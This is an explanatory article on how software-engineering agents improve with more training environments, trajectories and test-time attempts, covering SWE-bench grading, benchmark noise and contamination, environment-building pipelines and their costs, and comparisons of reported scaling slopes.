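# How software-engineering agents improve with more training environments, trajectories and test-time rollouts

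## What is being scaled and how it is measured

A software-engineering agent is a language model that works on a codebase by itself, reading files, running commands, editing code and submitting a change. Since 2023, researchers have mostly tested these agents on bugs that people had already reported and fixed on GitHub. From late 2024, several groups studied how fast agents improve with more training environments, more recorded attempts to learn from, and more attempts at each problem after training. Several found gains that roughly follow a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Interpreting these gains requires knowing what a score on the usual benchmark means and how precisely it can be measured.

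### One task, from issue to hidden tests

The benchmark is SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real issues from 12 Python repositories. One of them, django-11099, describes a bug in the web framework Django, whose username validators accept a name with a newline at the end. The validators compare each name with a regular expression that ends in a dollar sign, which in Python also matches just before a final newline. The human fix changed two lines of one file, replacing the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

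An agent working on this task receives the issue text and the codebase from before the fix, but not the fix or the tests. Its result is then graded with two sets of tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. For django-11099, such a test would give a validator a name with a trailing newline and check that the validator rejects it. The second set passes both before and after a correct fix, and checks that unrelated behaviour still works. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

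A *task instance* consists of a codebase at a given commit, a written issue and the hidden tests. The *executable environment* is a container with the codebase and its dependencies installed, so that the agent can run code and the grader can run the tests. Django-11099 is a fairly small task. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average SWE-bench task has a 195-word issue, a codebase of about 2,900 files and 364,000 lines (excluding tests), and a human fix that edits 33 lines. On average, about nine tests per task must go from failing to passing.

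A language model only produces text, so it needs a *scaffold*, made up of prompts, tools and a control loop, to turn that text into actions. SWE-rebench, a project that tests many models under identical conditions, uses a minimal scaffold. At each turn the model writes its reasoning and one command, and the scaffold executes the command and returns the output. This repeats until the model issues the submit command. OpenHands, another scaffold, provides a terminal and a file editor and also leaves the planning to the model, while Moatless Tools leads the model through predefined stages.

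A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, and a *trajectory* is the record of the thoughts, actions and outputs in that attempt. The successful trajectories that Pan and colleagues collected were each about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens (word fragments) long. The *resolve rate* is the percentage of task instances whose tests all pass after the agent's edit. It measures the model and scaffold together.

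Running all 2,294 tasks is expensive, so most papers use a subset. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks and leaves out those that require edits to more than one file. SWE-bench Verified has 500, and most of the scaling results use it. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

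### Learning from successes, and choosing among attempts

The standard way to turn environments into a better agent is *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*:

1. Run a model many times on the training tasks, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. The model may be a stronger *teacher model* or the very model under training.
2. Run the hidden tests on each result.
3. Discard every trajectory that failed.
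4. Train the target model to imitate the rest: given the issue and everything that has happened so far, it learns to predict the next thought and command.
5. Measure the resolve rate on separate tasks, preferably from other repositories.

The tests filter whole trajectories rather than single steps, so a clumsy or lucky success counts as much as a clean one. The number of trajectories also differs from the number of environments, because an easy task can yield dozens of successful trajectories and a hard one none. Pan and colleagues had 2,438 environments but trained on only 491 trajectories, because their sampling budget ran out first. To interpret a reported gain from "more data", readers need to know whether the number of environments or the number of trajectories increased.

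The third quantity is k, the number of rollouts the trained agent makes on each task. *Pass@k*, also known as coverage, is the share of tasks that at least one of the k rollouts solves. If an agent solves a task with probability p per rollout, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is the average of that chance over all tasks. To estimate it, researchers can make n ≥ k rollouts per task, count the c successes, and average 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) over all tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k rollouts from n.

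A user, however, wants one fix, so k candidates that include a correct one are of limited use. *Best@k* is the share of tasks solved when a *verifier* picks one of the k candidates. The verifier may be a model trained to estimate whether a trajectory succeeded, a set of tests that the system wrote for itself, or both, but it has no access to the hidden tests. Best@k can never exceed pass@k, and a verifier that picks at random does no better on average than a single rollout. In results from SWE-rebench (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 made five attempts at each of 57 tasks and resolved 60.9% on average. It solved 42 tasks (73.7%) at least once but only 24 every time. A perfect verifier could therefore have added about 13 points to the single-attempt average, and a real one would have added less.

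### The log-linear form

The trend that several papers report has the form

R = a + b log₂ N

where R is the resolve rate in percent, N is the quantity that grows, a is the value of the line at N = 1, and b is the number of percentage points that each doubling of N adds.

If b is 3, each doubling of the data adds three points. Going from 100 to 200 trajectories therefore adds 0.03 of a point per trajectory, while going from 1,600 to 3,200 adds less than 0.002. When there are already N items, the next one adds about b/(N ln 2) points. Under a log-linear trend, the second thousand trajectories should therefore add less than the first. Evidence against the trend would be a plateau on a logarithmic axis, where successive doublings add three points, then two, then none. On an ordinary axis both cases look like a flattening curve, so they are easier to tell apart on a logarithmic one. At b = 3,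 gaining ten points takes about ten times the data, and gaining twenty takes about a hundred times.

Such a line can describe only a middle range of N, at best. At N = 0 the formula gives minus infinity, although a model without this training has a finite resolve rate. At large N the formula eventually exceeds 100%, which is impossible for a resolve rate. The actual rate should level off well before 100%, because the remaining tasks are the hardest ones and the broken ones.

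A straight-line fit to resolve rates differs from the power laws of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Those laws describe the loss, the average penalty for poor predictions. A common fit is L = E + A/N^α, where N is the quantity being scaled. Each doubling of N removes a fixed fraction of the loss above the floor E, so the curve can continue indefinitely without reaching an impossible value. The loss is also less noisy than a resolve rate because it is averaged over a very large number of tokens, while a resolve rate counts passes and failures on a few hundred tasks. The regular curves seen in pretraining are therefore weak evidence that a handful of resolve rates follow a straight line.

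### How much of a gain is noise

An agent that resolves 172 of the 500 Verified tasks scores 34.4%. If the tasks are a random sample of possible tasks, the standard error is √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500), or about 2.1 percentage points. Two standard errors either way give a range from 30% to nearly 39%. At the same resolve rate, the standard error on the 300 tasks of Lite is 2.7 points. Many of the gains that papers report from one doubling are no larger than this.

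Even 2.1 is probably optimistic, since the calculation treats the tasks as independent and most of them come from a few projects. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists 850 tasks in the full benchmark from Django, 386 from the algebra library SymPy and 229 from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Together, these make up 64% of the total.

Comparing two models on the same tasks can be considerably more precise than their separate standard errors suggest. Suppose a second model resolves 187 of 500 tasks, three points more than the first. If the results are treated as independent, the difference of 3.0 points has a standard error of 3.0, too large to show that the second model is better. But on most tasks, both models succeed or both fail. If the second model alone solves 35 tasks and the first alone solves 20, only those 55 affect the difference, and its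 standard error falls to about √55/500, or 1.5 points. The gain is then two standard errors from zero. This calculation requires each model's result on every task, so two published totals are not enough.

The shape of a curve is harder to measure. With four models trained on N, 2N, 4N and 8N trajectories, a test for a plateau compares the last gain with the first. The difference between these gains has a standard error of about 4.2 points if the scores are independent, and still about 2 points with pairing as close as in the example. The test could easily miss a slope that fell from three points per doubling to zero.

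The same agent solves slightly different tasks on each run because sampling is random. Averaging five runs shrinks this variation by a factor of √5 but doesn't reduce the error from the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, solved 34 of SWE-rebench's 57 tasks in all five attempts and 17 in none. Only six tasks varied between runs, so the leaderboard gives a standard error of 0.66 points. That figure can only measure the variation between runs, because a sample of 57 tasks by itself implies a standard error of about six points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows the same pattern on 70 scientific computing tasks. The standard errors there stay at 3.5 to 4.5 points despite ten or more trials per task, because a given model solves two thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20%.

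Repeated runs are enough to compare agents on these particular tasks, but supporting a claim about software engineering in general requires more tasks. Each point on a training curve also usually represents only one trained model. A second training run with another random seed or another sample of trajectories might produce a different score, and repeated evaluations of the first model don't measure that variation.

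### SWE-bench Verified as a measure

A larger sample would not fix the benchmark's other faults. All 12 repositories are public, popular and written in Python, and both the issues and their fixes have been online for years. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, for up to 15 turns per task, to see whether they remembered the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the two-line fix described above, including the line numbers, when given only the label django-11099. Every model in the test could recall the exact fix or details of the wording for at least some tasks.

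Faulty tests are a separate problem. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found material faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests require details missing from the issue. One task from the code checker pylint requires a function named `get_annotation`, so any fix that uses another name fails. Other tests check behaviour outside the issue. For example, a SymPy task describes one bug, but its tests cover all three that the original change fixed.

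OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer informative for the strongest models, and it stopped reporting the score. The best published result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, but scores have since risen much further. R&D World (2026) lists 93.9% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 95.5% for Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports 96.0%, averaged over five trials. That is 480 of 500 tasks, so the model must pass at least 62 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers judged faulty. Some of these passes may come from good guesses based on a project's conventions, and some probably come from memory. On one task whose tests require an unmentioned parameter, GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning roughly which Django release had introduced it. Anthropic has argued that memorisation does not explain Mythos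 Preview's gains, but outsiders cannot easily separate the two causes.

By September Anthropic had also dropped Verified, and for Fable 5.1 it reported only scores on the Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal variants of SWE-bench. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks, as a replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

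These problems distort the scaling experiments less, which mostly concern smaller models with much lower scores. If the 82 faulty tasks stay unsolved at every N, the measured slope is about a sixth smaller than it would be on the other 418, but the shape of the curve doesn't change. Contamination in the base model should raise all points on a training curve by about the same amount, though fine-tuning could also make a model better at using fixes it has already memorized, which would look like a gain in skill. Comparisons between papers are less reliable, since even the set of tasks can differ. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an independent evaluation, uses 484 of the 500 tasks.

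SWE-rebench tries to avoid contamination by gathering issues and fixes that postdate the models' training data. It runs every model in the project's own scaffold with the same prompts. The project also publishes a separate collection of tasks for training. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that the evaluation set had grown to 860 Python tasks by June 2026. On the 57 tasks from early 2026, drawn from 46 repositories, Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 65.3%, GLM-5, a model with downloadable weights, has 62.8%, and the tenth-place model has 60.0%. With so few tasks, the order is largely uncertain. *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (AI-Radar, 2026) describes a later move to bigger batches, beginning with 110 tasks, which would reduce the standard error to about 4.5 points.

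The best fresh-task score was thus about 15 points below the best Verified score of the same months. The tasks, repositories and scaffold also differ, so the whole gap should not be attributed to memorisation. The leaderboard's history shows how much such differences matter. Between its January and February 2026 updates, the project changed the tasks, removed a limit of 80 steps per attempt, and began to supply the names of functions that some tests call. The score of Kimi K2.5, an open model from China, rose from 37.9% to 58.5%, and the score of the related Kimi K2 Thinking rose from 43.8% to 57.4%, which reversed their order.

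## Training environments: how they are built and whether their number matters

Rejection sampling needs tasks in which an agent can run the code and tests can check the result. GitHub holds millions of merged code changes, but hardly any are packaged as such tasks. Someone has to install the project as it was before the change, with dependencies that may have changed or disappeared since, and find tests that fail before the change and pass after it. Since late 2024, agents have taken over this work from people, and the largest datasets have grown from a few thousand tasks to a hundred thousand.

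### Starting from a real change

Pan and colleagues built much of SWE-Gym by hand. They found 358 established Python projects on GitHub with more than 500 pull requests (proposed code changes). A script turned the projects' histories into 64,689 candidate tasks with issues, code and tests but no working environment. The researchers then focused on 11 repositories and used configuration files and documentation to work out the dependencies for each version. They kept a task if the human fix passed more tests than the original code. About 200 hours of annotation produced 2,438 tasks, and their containers take up 6 TB.

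Most changes to a project have no written issue, so a dataset that requires one leaves out most of the project's history. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) started instead from commits, the individual saved changes. They used rules and a language model to pick interesting commits, and searched semi-manually for dependency versions that would build. They ran each commit's tests before and after the change to find those that went from failing to passing. Where a commit had no such tests, a model wrote them. A model also wrote the missing issue from the code change and the failing tests, a step known as back-translation. Without the tests in its prompt, it tended to write generic descriptions. The method produced 8,135 tasks, of which 4,578 come from ten repositories that are not in SWE-bench.

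*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) also uses an agent to install repositories. It starts with about 580,000 candidate tasks from 21,000 repositories. For each repository, the agent installs a recent snapshot, reads the errors and revises its script until the test suite runs. The same script is then used for every task from that repository. The pipeline runs the full suite with and without the human fix, repeats this three times, and drops tasks whose results vary across the repeats. The result is 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories in 20 programming languages, between 5% and 6% of the candidates.

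OpenSWE, from March 2026, covers only Python but many more repositories. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the four agents that build its environments. One reads the project's documentation, one writes the recipe for the container, and one writes the script that runs the tests. The last reads the logs and sends each problem back to the agent that caused it. It also checks for false successes, such as a script that always reports a pass. Starting from 572,114 pull requests, 64 machines produced 45,320 tasks from 12,800 repositories in about two weeks.

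Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, built 100,000 tasks from 5,200 repositories with a pipeline named Scale-SWE. One agent builds the environment, another writes tests, and a third writes the issue. To save computing, the environment agent builds environments for at most ten pull requests per repository. Each remaining pull request runs in the existing container with the closest pull-request number, since nearby numbers usually mean nearby dates. The pipeline discards pull requests whose tests fail there.

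A task that runs can still be useless. Fu and colleagues give two examples. In one, the issue asks for a check of the full commit hash, but the tests accept the first seven characters. In the other, the issue names the file and the text to change. Several pipelines therefore use language models to judge each task. Badertdinov and colleagues keep a task only if three different models rate the issue as clear enough. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar filter for environments made from both mined changes and synthetic tasks. It calls a model three times per criterion and rejects the environment if any valid answer is negative. Such filters still miss some faults. Four doctoral students checked 100 Scale-SWE tasks and accepted 94.

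### Starting from a working environment

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, reversed the order. They installed each project once and then broke it many times:

1. An agent installs the latest version of a repository and runs its tests. A person checks the commands and whether more than 80% of the tests pass.
2. Several methods then introduce bugs. A language model alters a function so that it fails, or rewrites the function from its header and description without seeing the original. A program makes mechanical edits, such as deleting a loop or inverting a condition. A model undoes an old pull request. Finally, a script combines bugs that have already worked.
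3. The test suite runs on each broken version, and a bug counts only if at least one previously passing test now fails.
4. A language model writes an issue from the bug, one failing test and the test output.

About half of the 100,074 candidate bugs passed the third step, leaving 50,137 tasks in 128 repositories. The work took about 20 hours of human labour. Yang and colleagues also tried the method on Flask, a web framework in SWE-bench. Building SWE-bench's 11 Flask tasks had taken an estimated 38 hours of labour, whereas SWE-smith produced 267 in 47 minutes for $2.47 in model fees.

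Unlike SWE-bench tasks, these tasks leave the failing tests in the repository, where the agent can find and run them. Yang and colleagues therefore consider them suitable for training but not for evaluation.

### What a task costs

SWE-smith cost about $1,360, or 2.7 cents per task, but that includes issue text for only 10,000 of the bugs. At the reported 2.54 cents per issue, writing issues for the rest would add about $1,020 and bring the cost to just under five cents per task.

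OpenSWE cost $891,000 to build, or $19.66 per task, about 400 times as much. Graphics processors account for $865,000 of this, presumably to run the language model behind the four agents. Storage, ordinary processors and networking come to less than 60 cents per task. Fu and colleagues then spent $576,000 on sampling trajectories and filtering, and trained on only about 9,000 of the environments, so the total comes to about $163 per environment used.

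Most of the cost gap arises because Yang and colleagues pay for one installation per repository and use it for about 400 tasks, while Fu and colleagues pay for a new installation for every task. Per repository, the cost is about $19 for Yang and colleagues (with all issues written) and $70 for Fu and colleagues. Whether it is fairer to compare cost per task or per repository depends on whether an agent learns more from another task or from another repository.

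### Tasks, repositories and containers

A claim to have more "environments" can refer to any of three counts:

| Dataset | Tasks | Repositories | Containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 11 | 2,438 |
| R2E-Gym (no SWE-bench projects) | 4,578 | 10 | 2,400 or 4,500 |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | 128 | about one per repository |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 3,617 | about one per task |
| Scale-SWE | 100,000 | 5,200 | at most 52,000 |
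| OpenSWE | 45,320 | 12,800 | 45,320 |

SWE-smith has more tasks than OpenSWE, but OpenSWE covers a hundred times as many repositories. SWE-smith's containers fit in 295 GB, while Yang and colleagues estimate that one container per task would have required 50 to 150 TB. Sharing containers reduces variety, because all tasks from a repository start from the same version of the code, apart from the bug.

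Published counts of containers and tasks disagree. Fu and colleagues list 2,400 containers for R2E-Gym, while *Hybrid-Gym* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 4,500. Fu and colleagues also credit Scale-SWE with 100,000 containers, although at ten containers per repository there could be at most 52,000. Fu and colleagues count 21,300 tasks in the original SWE-rebench collection of May 2025, while Zhao and colleagues count 7,500.

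The number of repositories can overstate variety. The data-analysis library pandas supplies nearly a third of SWE-Gym. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a training pool of 1,058 R2E-Gym tasks, of which pandas supplies 38% and the numerical library NumPy 15%. The pool nominally has ten repositories, but its effective number, commonly measured as one divided by the sum of the squares of the repositories' shares, is about five. By this measure, the pool is about as varied as one divided equally among five repositories.

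Having a separate container for each project seems to matter least. Xie and colleagues devised exercises that need no installed project, such as finding the function that matches a description and adding a comment to it. They covered 762 repositories with two container images. After training on these exercises and no complete bug fixes, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (32B) resolved 32.4% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 7.0%. A 7B model resolved 12.8% after training on 500 function-finding trajectories, compared with 10.6% for one trained on SWE-Gym's 491 trajectories of real fixes. The teacher models differed and the gap is within the noise, so this comparison doesn't prove that the exercises are better. Still, the results show that an agent can learn a good deal of the skill without a runnable copy of each project.

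### Varying one count at a time

Isolating the effect of variety requires holding the number of trajectories fixed. Pan and colleagues came close to this when they thinned their training set separately by trajectory, by task and by repository. They concluded that variety was not yet limiting performance and that more trajectories from the same tasks would help. But they had only 11 repositories, so the experiment could not show how much a hundred would help.

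Yang and colleagues trained copies of a 7B Qwen student model on 700 trajectories each, drawn from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories. All the trajectories came from mechanically made bugs. The resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repositories.

Four unevenly spaced data points are weak evidence for a logarithmic law. The step from 4 to 25 repositories covers more than two and a half doublings, while each later step covers only one, so the slope depends heavily on the four-repository model, which was trained on an average of 175 trajectories per project. Models of this size scored between about 6% and 14% in the paper's other comparisons, and scores in that range have a standard error of 1 to 1.5 points. Performance could have levelled off after 25 repositories and produced similar results. The experiment is good evidence that four repositories are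 too few, but weaker evidence about the difference between 50 and 100.

Xie and colleagues also found that more repositories helped, using a more extreme contrast. With 500 function-finding trajectories in each case, a model trained on 500 repositories did better than one trained on seven. They measured this on Easy 50, a set of 50 easier SWE-bench tasks, where the standard error can reach seven points because the set is so small. Training on the 12 repositories that make up SWE-bench gave no advantage.

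That last result seems to contradict a test by Yang and colleagues, who trained a 7B model on 700 trajectories from SymPy alone. It resolved 21.2% of a set of SymPy tasks, while a model trained on the same number of trajectories from 100 repositories resolved 13.6%. But the set had only 22 tasks, so the difference was fewer than two tasks. The results may also differ because a model learns less about a project from finding its functions than from fixing its bugs.

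The widest range comes from data analysis rather than bug fixing. *POSEIDON* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built 97,659 data-analysis tasks from 7,110 scientific repositories. It varied the share of repositories used from 20% to 100%, while keeping the number of trajectories, the average difficulty and the mix of task types fixed. Scores on four science benchmarks generally rose as the share increased, with small reversals. At 20%, which is still about 1,400 repositories, the trained model scored close to or below the untrained one on two of the benchmarks.

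The models' abilities before training could explain why 1,400 repositories were too few there when 11 were enough for a large gain in SWE-Gym. SWE-Gym started with models that often repeated the same action until they ran out of turns, and fine-tuning mostly reduced this repetition. Any repository can teach an agent to stop looping and make an edit. Newer models already do that, so their further improvement may depend more on seeing unfamiliar code.

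### Comparing whole datasets

Comparisons between complete datasets show larger differences, but the datasets differ in several ways. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on three datasets, using the same teacher and procedure. The model scored 22.0% on Verified before fine-tuning, and it reached 54.8% with SWE-Gym, 54.6% with SWE-smith and 64.0% with Scale-SWE. SWE-smith has 20 times as many tasks as SWE-Gym and nearly 12 times as many repositories, but training on it did not give a better result. Zhao and colleagues conclude that real data is better than a larger amount of synthetic data.

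The number of trajectories could account for much of Scale-SWE's lead. The teacher made five attempts per task, so SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks could supply at most 12,190 successful trajectories, while Scale-SWE supplied 71,498. That is at least two and a half doublings, so a gain of 3.6 points per doubling would be enough to close the gap. Pan and colleagues' earlier model, trained on the same SWE-Gym tasks, reached only 20.6%. A newer base model, a stronger teacher and probably more trajectories per task raised the SWE-Gym result by 34 points without new environments.

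Fu and colleagues compared OpenSWE with the original SWE-rebench collection, from which they could use 18,800 tasks in 3,300 repositories. They used two scaffolds, OpenHands and SWE-agent, which gives the model commands for viewing and editing files. The table shows resolve rates on Verified in percent for each source of training tasks:

| Model and scaffold | SWE-rebench | OpenSWE | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
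| 32B, OpenHands | 51.4 | 59.8 | 60.3 |
| 32B, SWE-agent | 50.2 | 62.4 | 61.4 |
| 72B, OpenHands | 62.4 | 65.0 | 65.5 |
| 72B, SWE-agent | 63.4 | 66.0 | 68.0 |

OpenSWE beats SWE-rebench in every row, and Fu and colleagues credit the quality and diversity of its environments. But OpenSWE also has 2.4 times as many tasks and nearly four times as many repositories, and they do not report how many trajectories each source supplied. If trajectories grew in proportion to tasks, each doubling would have to add almost ten points for quantity alone to explain the gap for the 32B model with SWE-agent, but only two points for the 72B model. Ten is implausible, especially because adding the SWE-rebench tasks to OpenSWE lowered the 32B model's score by a point. Quality, or chance differences between training runs, therefore probably explains part of the 32B gap. Quantity alone could explain the 72B gap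 of 2.6 points.

### Real or synthetic, easy or hard

Results from R2E-Gym are evidence against the view that real tasks teach more than synthetic ones. Jain and colleagues trained one model on 400 trajectories from tasks with real issues and another on 400 from tasks with generated issues and tests. The models scored 28.0% and 27.8% respectively, a difference of one task in 500. An experiment of this size could miss a true difference of several percentage points, but a large difference is unlikely.

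"Synthetic" means something different in SWE-smith, where the bug itself is artificial. Yang and colleagues tested the parts separately with a 7B model. Issues written by a language model did about as well as the original ones (7.7% and 7.8%). Bugs made by undoing pull requests gave 9.2%, by rewriting functions 8.8% and by mechanical edits 8.6%, but bugs that a model deliberately added to functions gave only 5.7%. These deliberate bugs make up 36% of SWE-smith, and undone pull requests less than 5%. SWE-smith's weak result in Zhao and colleagues' comparison may therefore reflect this mix rather than a general fault of artificial bugs. In a smaller comparison at 500 trajectories, Yang and colleagues' 32B model reached 28.2%, 7.6 points above SWE-Gym and level with R2E-Gym, though with a different scaffold.

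The evidence on difficulty looks more contradictory. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to rate tasks as easy, medium or hard. The teacher solved 58.6% of the easy tasks, 41.0% of the medium and 17.0% of the hard, so the ratings had some meaning. They then trained four 7B models on 500 successful trajectories each, with average difficulty scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The models resolved 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2% of Verified, differences that chance alone could easily produce. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on their scientific tasks with 30,000 trajectories per model and also found no consistent trend, although their average difficulty ranged only from 2.4 to 3.2 on a four-point scale.

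Fu and colleagues, by contrast, call difficulty filtering essential. They had a teacher attempt every task four times and kept only those it solved once or twice. This left about 13,000 trajectories from 9,000 of the 45,320 environments. Similar filters are now common. *Training the Whole Agent* removed tasks that a model solved in all four attempts, and *SWE-Master* (2026), which pools four of the earlier datasets, used 3 to 12 attempts per issue to gauge its difficulty.

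These findings conflict less than they appear to. Fu and colleagues' filter removes tasks that the teacher never solves, which has no effect in rejection sampling because those tasks contribute no trajectories anyway. It also removes tasks solved three or four times. Without the filter, each of these would contribute three or four trajectories, and the easiest tasks would dominate the training set. Yang and colleagues also found that too many trajectories from repeatedly solved tasks made the model worse, and they allowed at most three per task. Their difficulty experiment tested whether 500 trajectories from harder tasks teach more than 500 from easier ones. The harder tasks may teach no more, even if too many near-duplicate trajectories do harm.

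Filtering may also save compute without raising the score. In *SWE-Dev* (2025), training on a filtered set of trajectories gave nearly the same accuracy as training on the much larger unfiltered set. Fu and colleagues report no score for a model trained on their unfiltered tasks, or on all solved tasks with a cap of two trajectories each. The benefit of selecting for difficulty and the return on most of the $576,000 are therefore unmeasured.

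## Training trajectories: how far more of them raises resolve rates

Under rejection sampling, an environment affects the model only through the successful trajectories it produces. SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and OpenSWE all measured how the resolve rate changes as training continues or the number of trajectories grows. So did *Skywork-SWE* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025), which collected 10,169 Python tasks from 2,531 repositories. All five fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, using the general version in OpenSWE and the version specialised for code in the other four. The table gives the largest training set in each paper and the resulting score on SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task.

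| Training data | Teacher | Scaffold | Trajectories | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | OpenHands | 491 | 20.6 |
| R2E-Gym | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenHands variant | 3,321 | 34.4 |
| SWE-smith | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-agent | 5,016 | 40.2 |
| Skywork-SWE | eight models | OpenHands | 8,209 | 38.0 |
| OpenSWE | GLM-4.7 | SWE-agent | about 13,000 | 62.4 |

### What each curve covers

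Pan and colleagues trained on a quarter, a half and all of their 491 trajectories. The resolve rate rose consistently, most clearly for the 32B model, which had scored 7.0% before training. They report no sign of saturation, but they describe only the trend for repeated attempts at test time as log-linear.

The R2E-Gym curve is longer, running from 100 to 3,200 trajectories, or five doublings. Jain and colleagues found that the 32B model was still improving at the end, while a 14B model began to flatten at about 800 trajectories and finished at 26.8%. They describe diminishing returns for both. This is compatible with a log-linear trend for the 32B model, but the 14B model's flattening over the last two doublings is evidence against one.

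Jain and colleagues suggest that the larger model kept improving because it has more capacity. But *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 14B model on about 3,700 trajectories from newer teachers and reached 30.0%. This hints that the 14B model could have learned more from other data, although the 3.2-point difference is only slightly more than one standard error if the results are independent.

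Yang and colleagues claim only that performance increases with more trajectories. Two of their 32B models had resolve rates of 28.2% with 500 trajectories and 40.2% with 5,016, a rough slope of 3.6 points per doubling. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o produced the smaller set, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the larger one. The larger set also favoured the kinds of bugs that had worked best in earlier tests. The slope therefore combines the effects of quantity, teacher model and task selection.

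Zeng and colleagues make the strongest claim about how the number of trajectories affects resolve rates. They report "a clear log-linear trend" with no saturation at 8,209 trajectories, but give no fitted slope or measure of fit. Their model scored 6.4% before training.

Fu and colleagues also claim a log-linear trend, and they report fits for two model sizes and two scaffolds, with correlations from 0.88 to 0.97. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because scores can level off and still correlate strongly with the logarithm of the number of trajectories. For example, hypothetical scores of 50, 56, 59, 60 and 60 over four doublings have a correlation of 0.894, slightly higher than two of the four reported values.

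The OpenSWE curves may also show the effect of longer training rather than more trajectories. Fu and colleagues mention training on subsets of different sizes, but their horizontal axis is the number of training steps, and they describe the points as checkpoints. Their models made five passes through the data in batches of 128 trajectories, so one pass over 13,000 trajectories takes about 100 steps. If the points are checkpoints from a single run, those between steps 199 and 544 show the effect of training on the same trajectories again. The learning rate also fell during training, which often raises scores by itself. A curve from a single run therefore cannot predict how much collecting another 13,000 trajectories would help.

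### A slope from R2E-Gym

R2E-Gym allows a cleaner calculation, because the teacher and scaffold stayed the same. The model that Jain and colleagues trained on 400 synthetic-task trajectories scored 27.8%. This must be the 32B model, since the 14B model reached only 26.8% with the full set. The full set of 3,321 trajectories gave 34.4%, so

b = (34.4 − 27.8) / log₂(3,321 / 400) = 6.6 / 3.05 ≈ 2.2 points per doubling.

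If the two scores are independent, the standard error of this slope is nearly one point, so the range within two standard errors is about 0.3 to 4.1. If the two models succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, the standard error could be half as large. We also can't tell from two points whether the trend between them is straight.

The result for the 7B model is similar and no more certain. Liang and colleagues trained it on 400 R2E-Gym trajectories and measured a resolve rate of 7.8%. Jain and colleagues report 19.0% for the full set, but Liang and colleagues list 14.4%. The resolve rate therefore rises by 3.7 points per doubling of the trajectories if the full-set figure is 19.0%, or by 2.2 points if it is 14.4%.

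Most of the improvement came before the range this slope describes. The untrained 32B model scored 7.0%, so the first 400 trajectories added about 21 points, and the next 2,900 added fewer than seven. This fits the earlier observation that a few hundred examples are enough to teach a model the command format and stop some of its loops.

### Why the papers do not form one curve

All five results share a benchmark and a model family. To check whether they also follow the same trend, the next table extends the R2E-Gym line to the other training sets and compares its predictions with the measured scores.

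| Training data | Trajectories | R2E-Gym line (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 491 | 28.4 | 20.6 |
| SWE-smith, small set | 500 | 28.5 | 28.2 |
| SWE-smith, full set | 5,016 | 35.7 | 40.2 |
| Skywork-SWE | 8,209 | 37.2 | 38.0 |
| OpenSWE | about 13,000 | 38.7 | 62.4 |

Two results fall within a point of the line, but they are weak evidence for it because SWE-Gym is eight points below and OpenSWE nearly 24 above. Raising the resolve rate from 34.4% to 62.4% along this line would take 13 doublings, or about 26 million trajectories.

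The gap between SWE-Gym and the small SWE-smith set may come from the scaffold as well as the tasks, since changing the scaffold alone can shift scores this much. SWE-smith's final model scores 40.2% in SWE-agent, the scaffold it was trained in. Zeng and colleagues compared it with their own model in OpenHands and found it 6.8 points behind, which implies a score of about 31%.

The gap between Skywork-SWE and OpenSWE is larger still. OpenSWE had about 1.6 times as many trajectories, or two thirds of a doubling, and scored 24.4 points higher. If quantity were the only cause, each doubling would have to add 37 points. Several other things changed:

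- **Teacher:** GLM-4.7 replaced a mixture of older models.
- **Base model:** Fu and colleagues used the general Qwen2.5 model instead of the code version.
- **Context length:** The model could train on trajectories of up to 128,000 tokens, compared with 32,000.
- **Step limit:** The agent could take 300 steps per task instead of 100.

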